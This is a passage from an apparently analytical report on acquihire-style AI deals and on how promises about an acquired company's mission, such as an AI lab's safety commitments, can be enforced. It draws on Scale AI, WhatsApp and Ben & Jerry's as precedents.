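| Deal | Price | Who moved | Stated position on independence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept (AI agents), June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, other founders and much of the team | Adept would continue as a separate company | A small team stayed; its later condition is unclear |
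| Amazon and Covariant (robotics), August 2024 | $380 million | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | Covariant would keep serving its customers | New leaders took over; its later condition is unclear |
| Meta and Scale AI (training data), June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | The chief executive and about ten others | "Unequivocally, an independent company" | Still operating, with about 1,300 staff in mid-2026 |
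| Google and Windsurf (coding tools), July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and senior researchers | Windsurf would carry on under an interim chief executive | Another start-up bought it within days |
| Nvidia and Groq (AI chips), December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder and many of the staff | Groq would stay independent | Investors valued it at $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| Nvidia and Poolside (coding models), August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Nvidia offered jobs to 109 staff; the founders stayed | "Not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" | The founders had a new plan but did not disclose it |

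Google announced on a Friday that it had hired Windsurf's leaders, and by Monday the coding company Cognition had agreed to buy the rest of the business, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. Google's deal had left Windsurf independent, but a company that has just lost its leaders may have few attractive choices.

Groq lasted longer, though Nvidia seems to have taken most of its value. If $20 billion was a fair price for the licence and the staff, the $3.5 billion company that remained was worth about 15% of the total. Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that the great majority of the staff went to Nvidia, while other reports mention only executives and top engineers. Nvidia invested in Groq's August funding round, so it is now a shareholder as well as a licensee.

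Poolside is unusual because its three founders stayed. The company told investors that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips and lost the cluster when it missed the deadline. Its chief executive, Eiso Kant, had said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on its model, so Nvidia's 109 job offers may have covered nearly the whole technical team. The founders still control the company, but they may have few people left to build models with. Nvidia's investment valued Poolside at $12 billion before the new money, but that valuation is weak evidence of the company's strength because Nvidia agreed to it as part of a larger deal.

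Unlike most of these companies, Scale AI kept nearly all its staff and its technology, so it is a better test of whether legal independence is enough.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale pays people to write and label the examples that AI developers use to train their models. Its customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake that valued the company at about $29 billion, more than twice its valuation a year earlier. Meta's shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported that Scale's existing investors would receive the money as a dividend and keep some of their stake. One of those investors said there was "not a future of Scale as Scale".

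Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab but stayed on Scale's board. Customers asked whether Meta would now see their data. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, answered for Scale with several assurances:

- Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information.
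- Meta's own contracts with Scale would carry the same protections and restrictions as anyone else's.
- Wang would take no part in daily management and would withdraw from board discussions that raised a conflict of interest.

The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, repeated the message in a letter and an interview. He told Bloomberg that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

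These assurances were more specific than anything Google is known to have said about Character.AI's independence. They were only public statements, but customers whose contracts had confidentiality clauses could have sued over a leak. No evidence has emerged that Meta saw a competitor's data.

Several customers pulled back anyway. CNBC reported that Google and xAI had paused their work with Scale, and Verdict reported that Microsoft was considering leaving. OpenAI's finance chief first said the company would keep using Scale, but within days a spokesperson said OpenAI was phasing out the work (Fortune, 2025). VnExpress reported that some of Scale's contractors, who are paid by the task, logged in to find little or no work. In July Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its workforce.

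Meta's investment was probably not the only cause. OpenAI said it had started reducing its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Droege blamed the layoffs partly on Scale having expanded too fast. Scale had also just left clients' confidential training materials exposed, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. But the timing of the pauses at Google and xAI is hard to explain without Meta's investment. The head of Mercor, a competitor, also said he was seeing a "huge influx" of customers leaving Scale.

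Scale survived the deal, and in November 2025 its finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that the data business had grown every month since. That is compatible with a large initial loss of business, because the growth may have started from a low point. Revenue for 2025 was just under $1 billion, up about 15% from $870 million, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Before the deal, the expectation had been $2 billion, according to Newcomer.

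Droege also moved Scale's investment away from data labelling and towards building AI applications for large companies and governments, which had less reason to fear Meta. In July 2026 Scale appointed Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that applications were on course to overtake data within 18 months. In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Scale said it was still investing in that business.

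In September 2025 Droege even changed the company's mission statement, from "strengthen human sovereignty" under Wang to a promise to develop reliable AI systems for important decisions. Neither version was a formal safety mission.

### Why legal independence did not reassure customers

Meta had no votes, so it could not direct Scale as an owner would. But Scale's customers worried mainly about their information reaching Meta. A lab that orders training data reveals what it is trying to teach its next model, and often what its current model does badly. Meta now had a financial interest in nearly half of Scale. Scale's founder worked for Meta while sitting on Scale's board, and customers could not see what information passed between the two companies.

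Scale's customers also had reason to leave even if they thought a leak was unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching suppliers would cost a lab $5 million and a leak of its plans to Meta would cost it $200 million. The lab should leave if it thinks staying adds more than a 2.5% chance of a leak (5 ÷ 200). Scale could have kept every promise and still failed to persuade a cautious customer that the risk was that low. A right to sue would not have helped much, because a lab might never learn that a competitor had copied its plans.

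Stronger terms might have helped Scale. Wang could have left the board, and outside auditors chosen by customers could have checked who opened the customers' files. Scale said that security firms regularly tested its systems, but such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at showing what a director has told his employer. Even good audits might not have kept Google as a customer, since it could buy from Mercor and others.

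Scale's customers could protect themselves by leaving, but people who depend on a lab's safety commitments usually have no contract to cancel, so they cannot pressure the lab in the same way.

The same problem could affect safety work directly. Scale ran a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, that tested and ranked AI models from many developers. Even if its results stayed honest after the deal, the lab could lose much of its usefulness, because developers might hesitate to give unreleased models to a tester half-owned by a competitor, and readers might question any ranking that favoured Meta.

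### How US authorities have responded

US notification rules help explain how these deals are structured. Companies must report large share purchases only if the shares carry votes, and Meta's shares in Scale did not. The authorities generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, but a non-exclusive one as an ordinary contract. However, if companies chose a structure to avoid notification, the rules let the authorities disregard that structure and judge the deal by its substance.

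The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly asked Amazon for details of the Adept deal in 2024, but announced no case. The Justice Department has looked into Google's deal with Character.AI, and has gone further than the FTC with Nvidia's deal with Groq. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a September 2026 New York Times report that the department opened its inquiry soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek fines, but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

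Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" to reward entrepreneurs and benefit consumers. As Stanciuc points out, this defends the result but does not answer whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review. She also thinks the department would struggle to prove its case, because antitrust law generally concerns control and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. She may overstate the difficulty, because the main US merger statute also covers the purchase of part of a company's assets. But a judge would have to accept Fridman's view that know-how is an asset.

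A fine would probably not deter such deals. The maximum penalty for failing to notify is roughly $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year. That is 0.1% of what Nvidia reportedly paid. Delay would worry a buyer more, since a review can hold up a deal for months while the engineers receive other offers. Some US lawmakers have criticised Nvidia's deals for bypassing merger review, according to Yang, but Congress has not changed the rules to cover them.

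### How European authorities have responded

The European Commission and Germany's Federal Cartel Office examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024. Like the UK authority, they concluded that hiring the team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger, but neither could act on that conclusion.

Inflection was too small for the deal to need EU approval, so the Commission relied on requests from seven member states for jurisdiction to review it. That September, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests and the Commission closed the matter. Germany can review some purchases of small companies if the price is high enough, but the Cartel Office found that Inflection had done too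 little business in Germany.

This leaves some room for a European challenge to a later deal. A few member states can call in mergers below the usual thresholds and can still refer them to the Commission. But as of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the Cartel Office appears to have blocked or attached conditions to a licence-and-hire deal.

Britain can also review minority investments that give an investor "material influence" over a company's commercial policy. Weil notes that the Competition and Markets Authority was prepared to find such influence in a contract alone, such as one that locked a lab into a single supplier. But the authority had investigated five AI partnerships by April 2025 and found that it had no power to review four of them. The government was also planning to make the tests more predictable.

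### What a merger condition could require

An authority that can block a merger can usually approve it with conditions. It may require the buyer to sell part of the business or make commitments about its conduct. For an AI lab, it could in principle require the buyer to keep customers' data separate, fund a safety team for a fixed period, or get an independent director's consent before weakening a stated policy. A trustee, paid by the buyer but answerable to the authority, could check compliance.

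Such a condition would be much stronger than a contract between a lab and its new owner. The buyer could not amend it by signing for both sides. The authority could impose fines, and would have less reason than a founder to avoid a quarrel with the company.

The main obstacle is that a condition must normally address a loss of competition, the same limit that kept the UK authority from considering Inflection's safety commitments. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the European Commission made it promise not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years. Google also had to store the data separately, under a trustee's supervision. The Commission's reason was that the data could have strengthened Google's position in advertising, not that users' privacy needed protection. A safety condition would need a similar link to competition.

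No authority appears to have imposed a condition protecting an AI lab's safety mission. The closest precedent may be Rupert Murdoch's 1981 purchase of The Times and The Sunday Times, which the British government allowed on condition that independent directors approve the appointment and dismissal of editors. Harold Evans, the editor of The Times, still resigned under pressure from Murdoch a year later. The conditions stayed in force until 2022, when the government released Murdoch's company from them at the company's request.

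## Stronger written terms outside AI: WhatsApp and Ben & Jerry's

Most of the promises in the AI deals were weak, unpublished or both, so they are poor evidence of whether a carefully written promise would be kept. Two sales outside AI are better evidence. WhatsApp's founders sold their messaging company to Facebook in 2014 after making public promises to its users, and a US regulator told Facebook to keep those promises. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under a contract that created a board Unilever could neither choose nor, on paper, dismiss.

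### What WhatsApp promised its users

Jan Koum and Brian Acton disliked advertising and charged many of their users about a dollar a year instead. When they announced the sale in February 2014, Koum told users that WhatsApp would remain autonomous and that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion, mostly in shares, for a company with 55 employees.

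In April 2014, Jessica Rich, the FTC's head of consumer protection, wrote to Facebook and WhatsApp. She said that WhatsApp's promises about data exceeded those Facebook made to its own users, and that WhatsApp "must continue to honor these promises", as Hunton quotes the letter. Breaking them could violate the federal law against unfair and deceptive practices, and possibly an existing FTC order against Facebook. According to PhoneArena's *FTC approves Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp*, the companies would need users' "affirmative consent" before using their data for advertising.

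The letter turned a public statement into something a regulator had said it might enforce. But the strict consent rule applied only to data that WhatsApp had collected under its old promises. For new data, the letter only recommended that the companies let users opt out.

The promise about data lasted two and a half years, until August 2016, when WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to improve advertising there. Existing users could refuse the advertising use for a limited time, but new users could not. EPIC (2016), a privacy group, complained to the FTC and cited the 2014 letter, but the FTC never announced a case over the change.

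The European Commission did act, though on narrower grounds. During the Commission's 2014 review of the purchase, Facebook had said it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found that this was already technically possible at the time and that Facebook's staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.6% of the announced price, for supplying misleading information. The Commission left its approval of the deal in place, so Facebook could continue to own WhatsApp and seek ways to use its data.

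### A clause that paid the founders

Koum and Acton had a more private protection. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that they were to receive part of their payment in shares over four years. If Facebook introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent, they could claim all the remaining shares at once.

Acton tried to use the clause in 2017, as Facebook was planning to make money from the app. Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such plans and had not put them into effect. Acton decided not to fight and left about a year before his last shares were due, giving up roughly $850 million by his account. He later put $50 million into the rival messaging service Signal.

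Koum announced his departure in April 2018. The Wall Street Journal estimated that the two men would together give up about $1.3 billion, but Bloomberg later reported that Koum had remained formally employed, which let him keep receiving shares.

The clause had two weaknesses that better wording about "exploring" would not have fixed. Each year it became cheaper for Facebook to break, because the founders had fewer unvested shares, and by the end of 2018 breaking it would have cost Facebook nothing. The payout also went to the founders, who could leave with the money while users still got the advertising.

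Facebook, by then called Meta, announced advertising in WhatsApp in June 2025. The ads appear in a separate tab for status updates and public channels, so a defender could say that they don't interrupt conversations, which fits Koum's wording. But he and Acton had campaigned against advertising as a business, and few users in 2014 would have expected any ads. Meta kept WhatsApp free of advertising for eleven years, and the founders' clause cannot explain the last six. Meta had plenty of other income and probably feared driving users to competitors.

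### The terms Ben & Jerry's obtained

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened their first shop in Vermont in the late 1970s and made political campaigning part of the brand. By 1999 Ben & Jerry's share price had halved in six years and several buyers were interested. Unilever (2000) announced an offer of $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that a group including Cohen had offered $38. Unilever, the highest bidder, also agreed to protect the company's mission, so it is not clear that the company had to accept a lower price for that protection.

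Vermont law let Ben & Jerry's directors consider employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, so they had at least some freedom to refuse Unilever's offer. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012), by Antony Page and Robert Katz, disputes the popular legend that the law forced them to accept it.

The full merger agreement is public because Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, attached it to a lawsuit. Its main terms on control were these:

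- The board would have eleven seats. Seven belonged to independent directors drawn at first from the existing board, two to people chosen by an outside organisation called Meadowbrook Lane, one to Unilever and one to the chief executive.
- Directors served for a year at a time. Each group chose its own candidates, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect them.
- Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.
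- The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the essential character of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing its standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, if a majority reasonably thought the action would harm the brand.

Unilever kept considerable power over Ben & Jerry's. It could hire and fire the chief executive after consulting two directors, and it had the final say on the annual business plan. It was also responsible for finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not assign to the board. A decision to close a factory or sell a foreign business could therefore belong to either Unilever or the board, depending on how it was described.

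The agreement also required Ben & Jerry's to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for inflation and growth in the volume of ice cream sold. The board decided how to divide the money between the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and other causes. After ten years, the payments would continue only while Unilever found the Foundation's work "reasonably acceptable".

### Who had the right to sue

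Newspapers in 2000 made the enforcement terms sound strong. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement, and that this would guarantee that nobody interfered with the social mission.

The contract is much narrower. It names two directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, and provides for payment of their reasonable legal fees. But they could enforce only certain terms, including employees' benefits, a two-year limit on job cuts, five years of substantial operations in Vermont, and a $5 million fund for small suppliers with social aims. These terms do not include the social mission or the brand. The two men had to act together, and the clause names no successors.

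The contract also let directors sue over their removal, candidates sue if Unilever refused to appoint them, and the Foundation enforce an initial gift of $5 million. It gave no outsider the right to sue over the social mission itself. The obvious party to bring that claim was Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever was about to own.

The sale agreement protected Unilever's money more carefully than Ben & Jerry's social mission. If Ben & Jerry's had broken off the sale in certain ways, it would have owed Unilever a fixed $11.9 million, described in the agreement as a reasonable estimate of the harm. The clauses on the social mission set no comparable sum.

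### Two decades of cooperation

The arrangement worked far better than its gaps would suggest. In 2008 the chief executive, a Unilever appointee, proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would violate the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan, according to van den Hoek. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) recounts that the board also resisted cheaper ingredients and set standards that excluded genetically modified ones. The memorandum gives one side of a lawsuit, but other sources support its outline of these years.

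Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer had said that the board's permanence distinguished the deal from other purchases of socially responsible companies. The Foundation's brief quotes him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." WhatsApp's founders had no such protection, because Facebook could wait until all their shares had vested.

The permanence of the terms probably does not fully explain the peace between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever. Ben & Jerry's campaigns helped to sell ice cream, and its former chief executive Jostein Solheim argued that abandoning them would have undermined the value of what Unilever had bought. A safety mission may also help an AI lab sell its products, but the lab's owner is more likely than Unilever to have a customer who will pay a great deal for an exception to that mission.

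### The West Bank sale and the first lawsuit

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Its independent board had decided unanimously that the sales were inconsistent with the brand. Its parent, Unilever, said at first that it recognised the board's right to decide. But this became the first board decision to be seriously expensive for Unilever, as the pension funds of several US states began selling Unilever shares and the company faced possible sanctions under state laws against boycotting Israel.

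In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business, and the right to use the brand there, to Avi Zinger, the local licensee. Unilever argued that the sale was a financial and operational matter, which the agreement left to the parent company. The board could reply that the agreement let it block a trademark licence. The board voted five to two to sue, and told the court that the founders had insisted on explicit language to protect the brand, as Fortune (2022) reported.

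The board asked for an emergency order to stop the sale from taking effect. The merger agreement provided that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle the injured party to such an order. The judge still required the board to show harm, and refused the order because the harm it predicted was too speculative.

The two sides settled in December 2022. Ice cream remained on sale across Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*, so the board lost on the question it had sued over. Unilever agreed to "respect and acknowledge" the board's primary responsibility for the mission and to work with it in good faith, but these promises were hardly clearer than the ones the parties had just spent six months fighting over. Unilever also agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair,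 Anuradha Mittal, and, under an amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group supporting Palestinian farmers.

### How Magnum emptied the board

The board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and several later statements about the war, and of threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members. The board later added that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, had stopped a post for President Trump's inauguration because it mentioned Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company. It said the mission had moved towards "one-sided, highly controversial, and polarizing topics" that put Unilever and its employees at risk.

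The contract gives each side something to work with. The mission statement attached to it promises to seek "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice", and the agreement lets the mission evolve. But the statement also calls the mission "nonpartisan", and most of the listed priorities concern packaging, farming and suppliers. An AI lab's commitment to "safety" could cause the same trouble, because a buyer can accept the word and dispute every application of it. (DeepMind's proposed charter would have faced this problem too.)

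In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it would replace Dave Stever, the chief executive. The board says Unilever punished him for cooperating with the board, while Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. The board also says Unilever gave it four days to respond and announced the decision before the advisory committee existed. If so, Unilever probably broke its duty to consult, but the decision would have been Unilever's even if it had consulted properly. Greenfield resigned that September, saying that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated was gone (Fortune (2025)).

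Unilever was meanwhile spinning off its ice-cream brands as a new company, Magnum, which became independent on 6 December 2025. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's unusual governance.

Within ten days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's internal rules. Directors could now serve no more than nine years, including years already served, and had to sign a new code of conduct. The limit disqualified Mittal at once and two others by the end of the year. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of Ben & Jerry's social mission whom the independent directors had nominated. By late January six of the eight remaining directors had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's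 *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

According to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026), Magnum says that it removed nobody and that the directors had become "ineligible". The nine-year limit matches the British governance code, which treats longer service as a possible threat to a director's independence. But the code's rule exists to keep directors independent of management, and Magnum used the limit to remove directors whose independence had caused the dispute. The 2000 agreement sets no term limit for these directors and says that Unilever "shall not otherwise remove" them, but that wording protects them very little if an owner can write a rule that disqualifies whomever it likes.

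Magnum also calls Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" and says she fostered a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Unilever for defamation and says it threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct unless she left (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)). Even if Magnum is right about her, that would be a reason to remove only one director. The agreement left that decision to her colleagues, which is a weakness if they protect each other.

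The Foundation lost its funding during the same dispute. It had received more than $68 million over 24 years, or about $2.8 million a year. In 2025 Unilever ordered its first audit of the Foundation and withheld most of that year's payment until the audit was over. The Foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing. Magnum then demanded limits on trustees' terms and on their criticism of Magnum. The Foundation asked to join the lawsuit after the money stopped, and the court allowed it in early 2026, according to *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026).

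### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, and made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He held that the agreement's "plain meaning" gave the independent directors and the Foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

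As the plaintiffs had argued, this reading leaves Unilever to police itself, which they said could hardly have been the purpose of an independent board. But the agreement's drafters listed who could enforce which clauses, down to two named individuals, and left out the clauses on the mission. It is understandable that the judge took such a careful list seriously.

The judge let claims about payments proceed, but reports differ on whether claims about the board can too. Claims Journal says the ruling against suits on the company's behalf covered the appointment and removal of directors, whereas DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) says a dispute about the board's governance will continue. Both could be true, because the agreement lets individual directors sue over their own removal even if they cannot sue for the company.

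Cohen is now campaigning under the slogan "Free Ben & Jerry's" for Magnum to sell the company (Fortune (2026)). He told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the question was whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". Magnum has given no sign that it will sell.

| Promise | Who could enforce it? | What ended or weakened it? | How long did it hold? |
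|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's data stays out of Facebook's advertising | The FTC | New terms of service, 2016 | 2½ years |
| No advertising on WhatsApp | The founders, until their shares vested in 2018 | Ads in a separate tab, 2025 | 11 years |
| Ben & Jerry's board protects the mission and brand | Nobody outside the company, according to the 2026 ruling | Sale of the Israeli business, 2022 | 22 years |
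| Annual payments to charity | In dispute | Withheld funds, 2025 | About 25 years |
| Unilever cannot remove independent directors | The individual directors | Nine-year limit, 2025 | 25 years |

Van den Hoek concluded in 2025 that formal control over board seats had proved surprisingly durable, much more so than contractual commitments about conduct. Months later, Magnum removed the independent directors. She still seems right that board seats last longer than commitments about conduct, since the seats outlasted the board's authority over the brand by three years. But the seats depended on a promise by the only shareholder, and the directors have not yet shown that a court will restore them.

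### What sellers usually ask for

Ben & Jerry's was also unusual in asking for so much. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, 2021) examines what directors negotiate when the law lets them consider people other than shareholders, as it does in more than thirty US states. It looks at over a hundred sales to private-equity firms across two decades, all governed by such laws, and checks what shareholders and each of the other groups gained.

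Shareholders received large premiums over the market price, and executives and directors often did well personally. Employees sometimes got a temporary assurance about pay and benefits, but generally had no right to enforce it. Suppliers, local communities and the environment got almost nothing. Directors were free to bargain for these groups but rarely did. The researchers attribute this mainly to incentives, since directors' pay and reputations depend on shareholders and they have little to gain from protecting anyone else.

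Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo later examined Twitter's sale in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (2023). Elon Musk paid $44 billion for the company in 2022, about 38% above the share price before he disclosed his stake, so shareholders gained more than $10 billion. Twitter had spent years advertising its values and its care for employees, but the study found that its leaders had negotiated almost nothing to protect either. The agreement promised comparable pay and severance for a year but gave employees no right to enforce this. Musk dismissed about half of them within days of taking over.

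Both studies have limits. Private-equity firms compete heavily on price, and the directors of an ordinary company may care less about its mission than a founder does. A study of completed sales misses directors who protected employees by turning a buyer away. Twitter's directors had a duty to seek the best price, although the larger study suggests that more freedom might have changed little. Van den Hoek treats Ben & Jerry's as a challenge to the view that sellers neglect everyone but shareholders. It is a good counterexample, but the company had two famous founders and a brand that depended on their politics.

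The founders of some AI labs now have more freedom than Twitter's directors had. In a 2026 case about MPower Financing, a student lender, a Delaware judge considered for the first time how the duty to seek the best price applies to a public benefit corporation (Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026)). He ruled that its directors do not have to maximise the price, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). The directors of a lab such as Anthropic could therefore accept less money in exchange for firmer terms. But the ruling only permits this, and the private-equity study provides extensive evidence that directors make little use of such permission.

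### An outside holder

The strongest terms in the Ben & Jerry's agreement were those that people could enforce without the company's help. For instance, Morgan and Furman had the right to enforce the supplier fund clause, so the parties needed their consent to change the fund in July 2000, but nobody had an equivalent right over the social mission.

An AI lab's sale agreement could give this role to an independent foundation with a veto over amendments, as in the stronger version of the hypothetical Alder covenant. The agreement would list every clause the foundation could enforce in its own name, including those on military use or safety testing. The foundation would choose its own trustees under rules the buyer could not alter. It would also have the right to read sensitive contracts, because it cannot sue over a use it doesn't know about.

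Such a foundation could still become timid or eccentric. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had to avoid disparaging the company and needed Unilever's approval for new trustees, so its funding depended partly on keeping the company satisfied. An AI lab's foundation should accept neither condition. But a foundation that answers to nobody can drift from its purpose, which was Unilever's complaint about the board. A narrow list of forbidden uses would limit the damage but would miss uses that nobody had foreseen. Classified work is a harder problem because a government may refuse to let the trustees see the contract.

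### Money to enforce the terms

A right to sue is of little use to a foundation that cannot afford lawyers. Unilever's promise to reimburse Morgan and Furman was a good idea, but it covered the wrong clauses and required them to spend the money first and then claim it back from their opponent. In the sale of a lab, the buyer could instead pay a fixed sum into an independent account at closing. Half a percent of a $2 billion purchase would provide $10 million.

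The money would make a threat to sue more believable, and perhaps prevent some breaches, but it would not create a legal right the foundation lacks. The Ben & Jerry's board found lawyers for two long lawsuits and still lost most of its claims. The second lawsuit also took 21 months to reach a ruling on which claims could go ahead, and a buyer could train and replace several generations of AI models in that time. The foundation would therefore need quick private arbitration, with an agreement that the disputed use must stop until the arbitrator decides.

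### Payments that follow a formula

The charitable payments lasted about 25 years, partly because a formula set the amount and nobody had to negotiate it each year. A formula also helps in court, since a judge can tell far more easily whether a company paid $2 million than whether it respected a mission.

A buyer could agree to fund outside safety research at 1% of what it spends on computing for the lab's models. If it spent $10 billion, the researchers would receive $100 million, and their budget would grow with the systems they studied. The agreement would have to define computing broadly, or the buyer could reduce the payment by moving the spending to another division. The agreement should also omit anything like the "reasonably acceptable" test that Unilever gained after ten years.

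The agreement could also require the buyer to pay for a breach. A better version of the WhatsApp clause would have no end date and pay the foundation, so the founders could not profit from a broken promise. The sum would need some relation to the likely harm, because US courts refuse to enforce penalties. A very rich buyer might still break the promise and pay. If a forbidden contract is worth $3 billion and the breach costs $500 million, the clause makes the contract less attractive but does not prevent it.

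### A veto share

A veto share, often called a golden share, lets its holder block certain decisions no matter how many ordinary shares others own. Reuters created one in 1984 to protect the independence of its journalism, and gave it to a separate company with its own trustees. The share therefore already existed when the Canadian group Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, and nobody had to persuade Thomson to create it. The deal required the trustees to waive a limit on how much any shareholder could own. They agreed, and the combined company adopted the Reuters principles.

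When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government obtained a share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. That September U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the government threatened to use its powers, The Wall Street Journal reported. The buyer gave way within weeks, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board spent years in court. A company has much more to fear from a government shareholder than from a charity, and a government may use its veto to please voters. Sergey Brin's worry about outsiders with a platform applies even more when they hold a veto.

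An AI lab could issue one such share to a foundation before it looked for a buyer. The lab's charter would require the foundation's consent to remove independent directors, change the mission, or license the models for a listed use. The buyer could not cancel the share by amending a contract with its own subsidiary. The buyer would also not own the whole lab, which weakens the argument that the lab's directors need to serve only the parent.

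But the share would protect only the company that issued it, and an AI lab's value can leave that company quickly. In the hypothetical sale of Alder to Brock, the researchers moved to Brock's own division in the second year and built a new model there. A foundation's veto over Alder would then have applied to a company with an old model and no researchers. To prevent this, the charter would have to require consent before Alder transferred its code or released its staff from their contracts, and Brock would have to accept the same limits on any model its division built with that code or staff. Even then, the researchers could resign and join Brock as individuals, much as Inflection's staff joined Microsoft.
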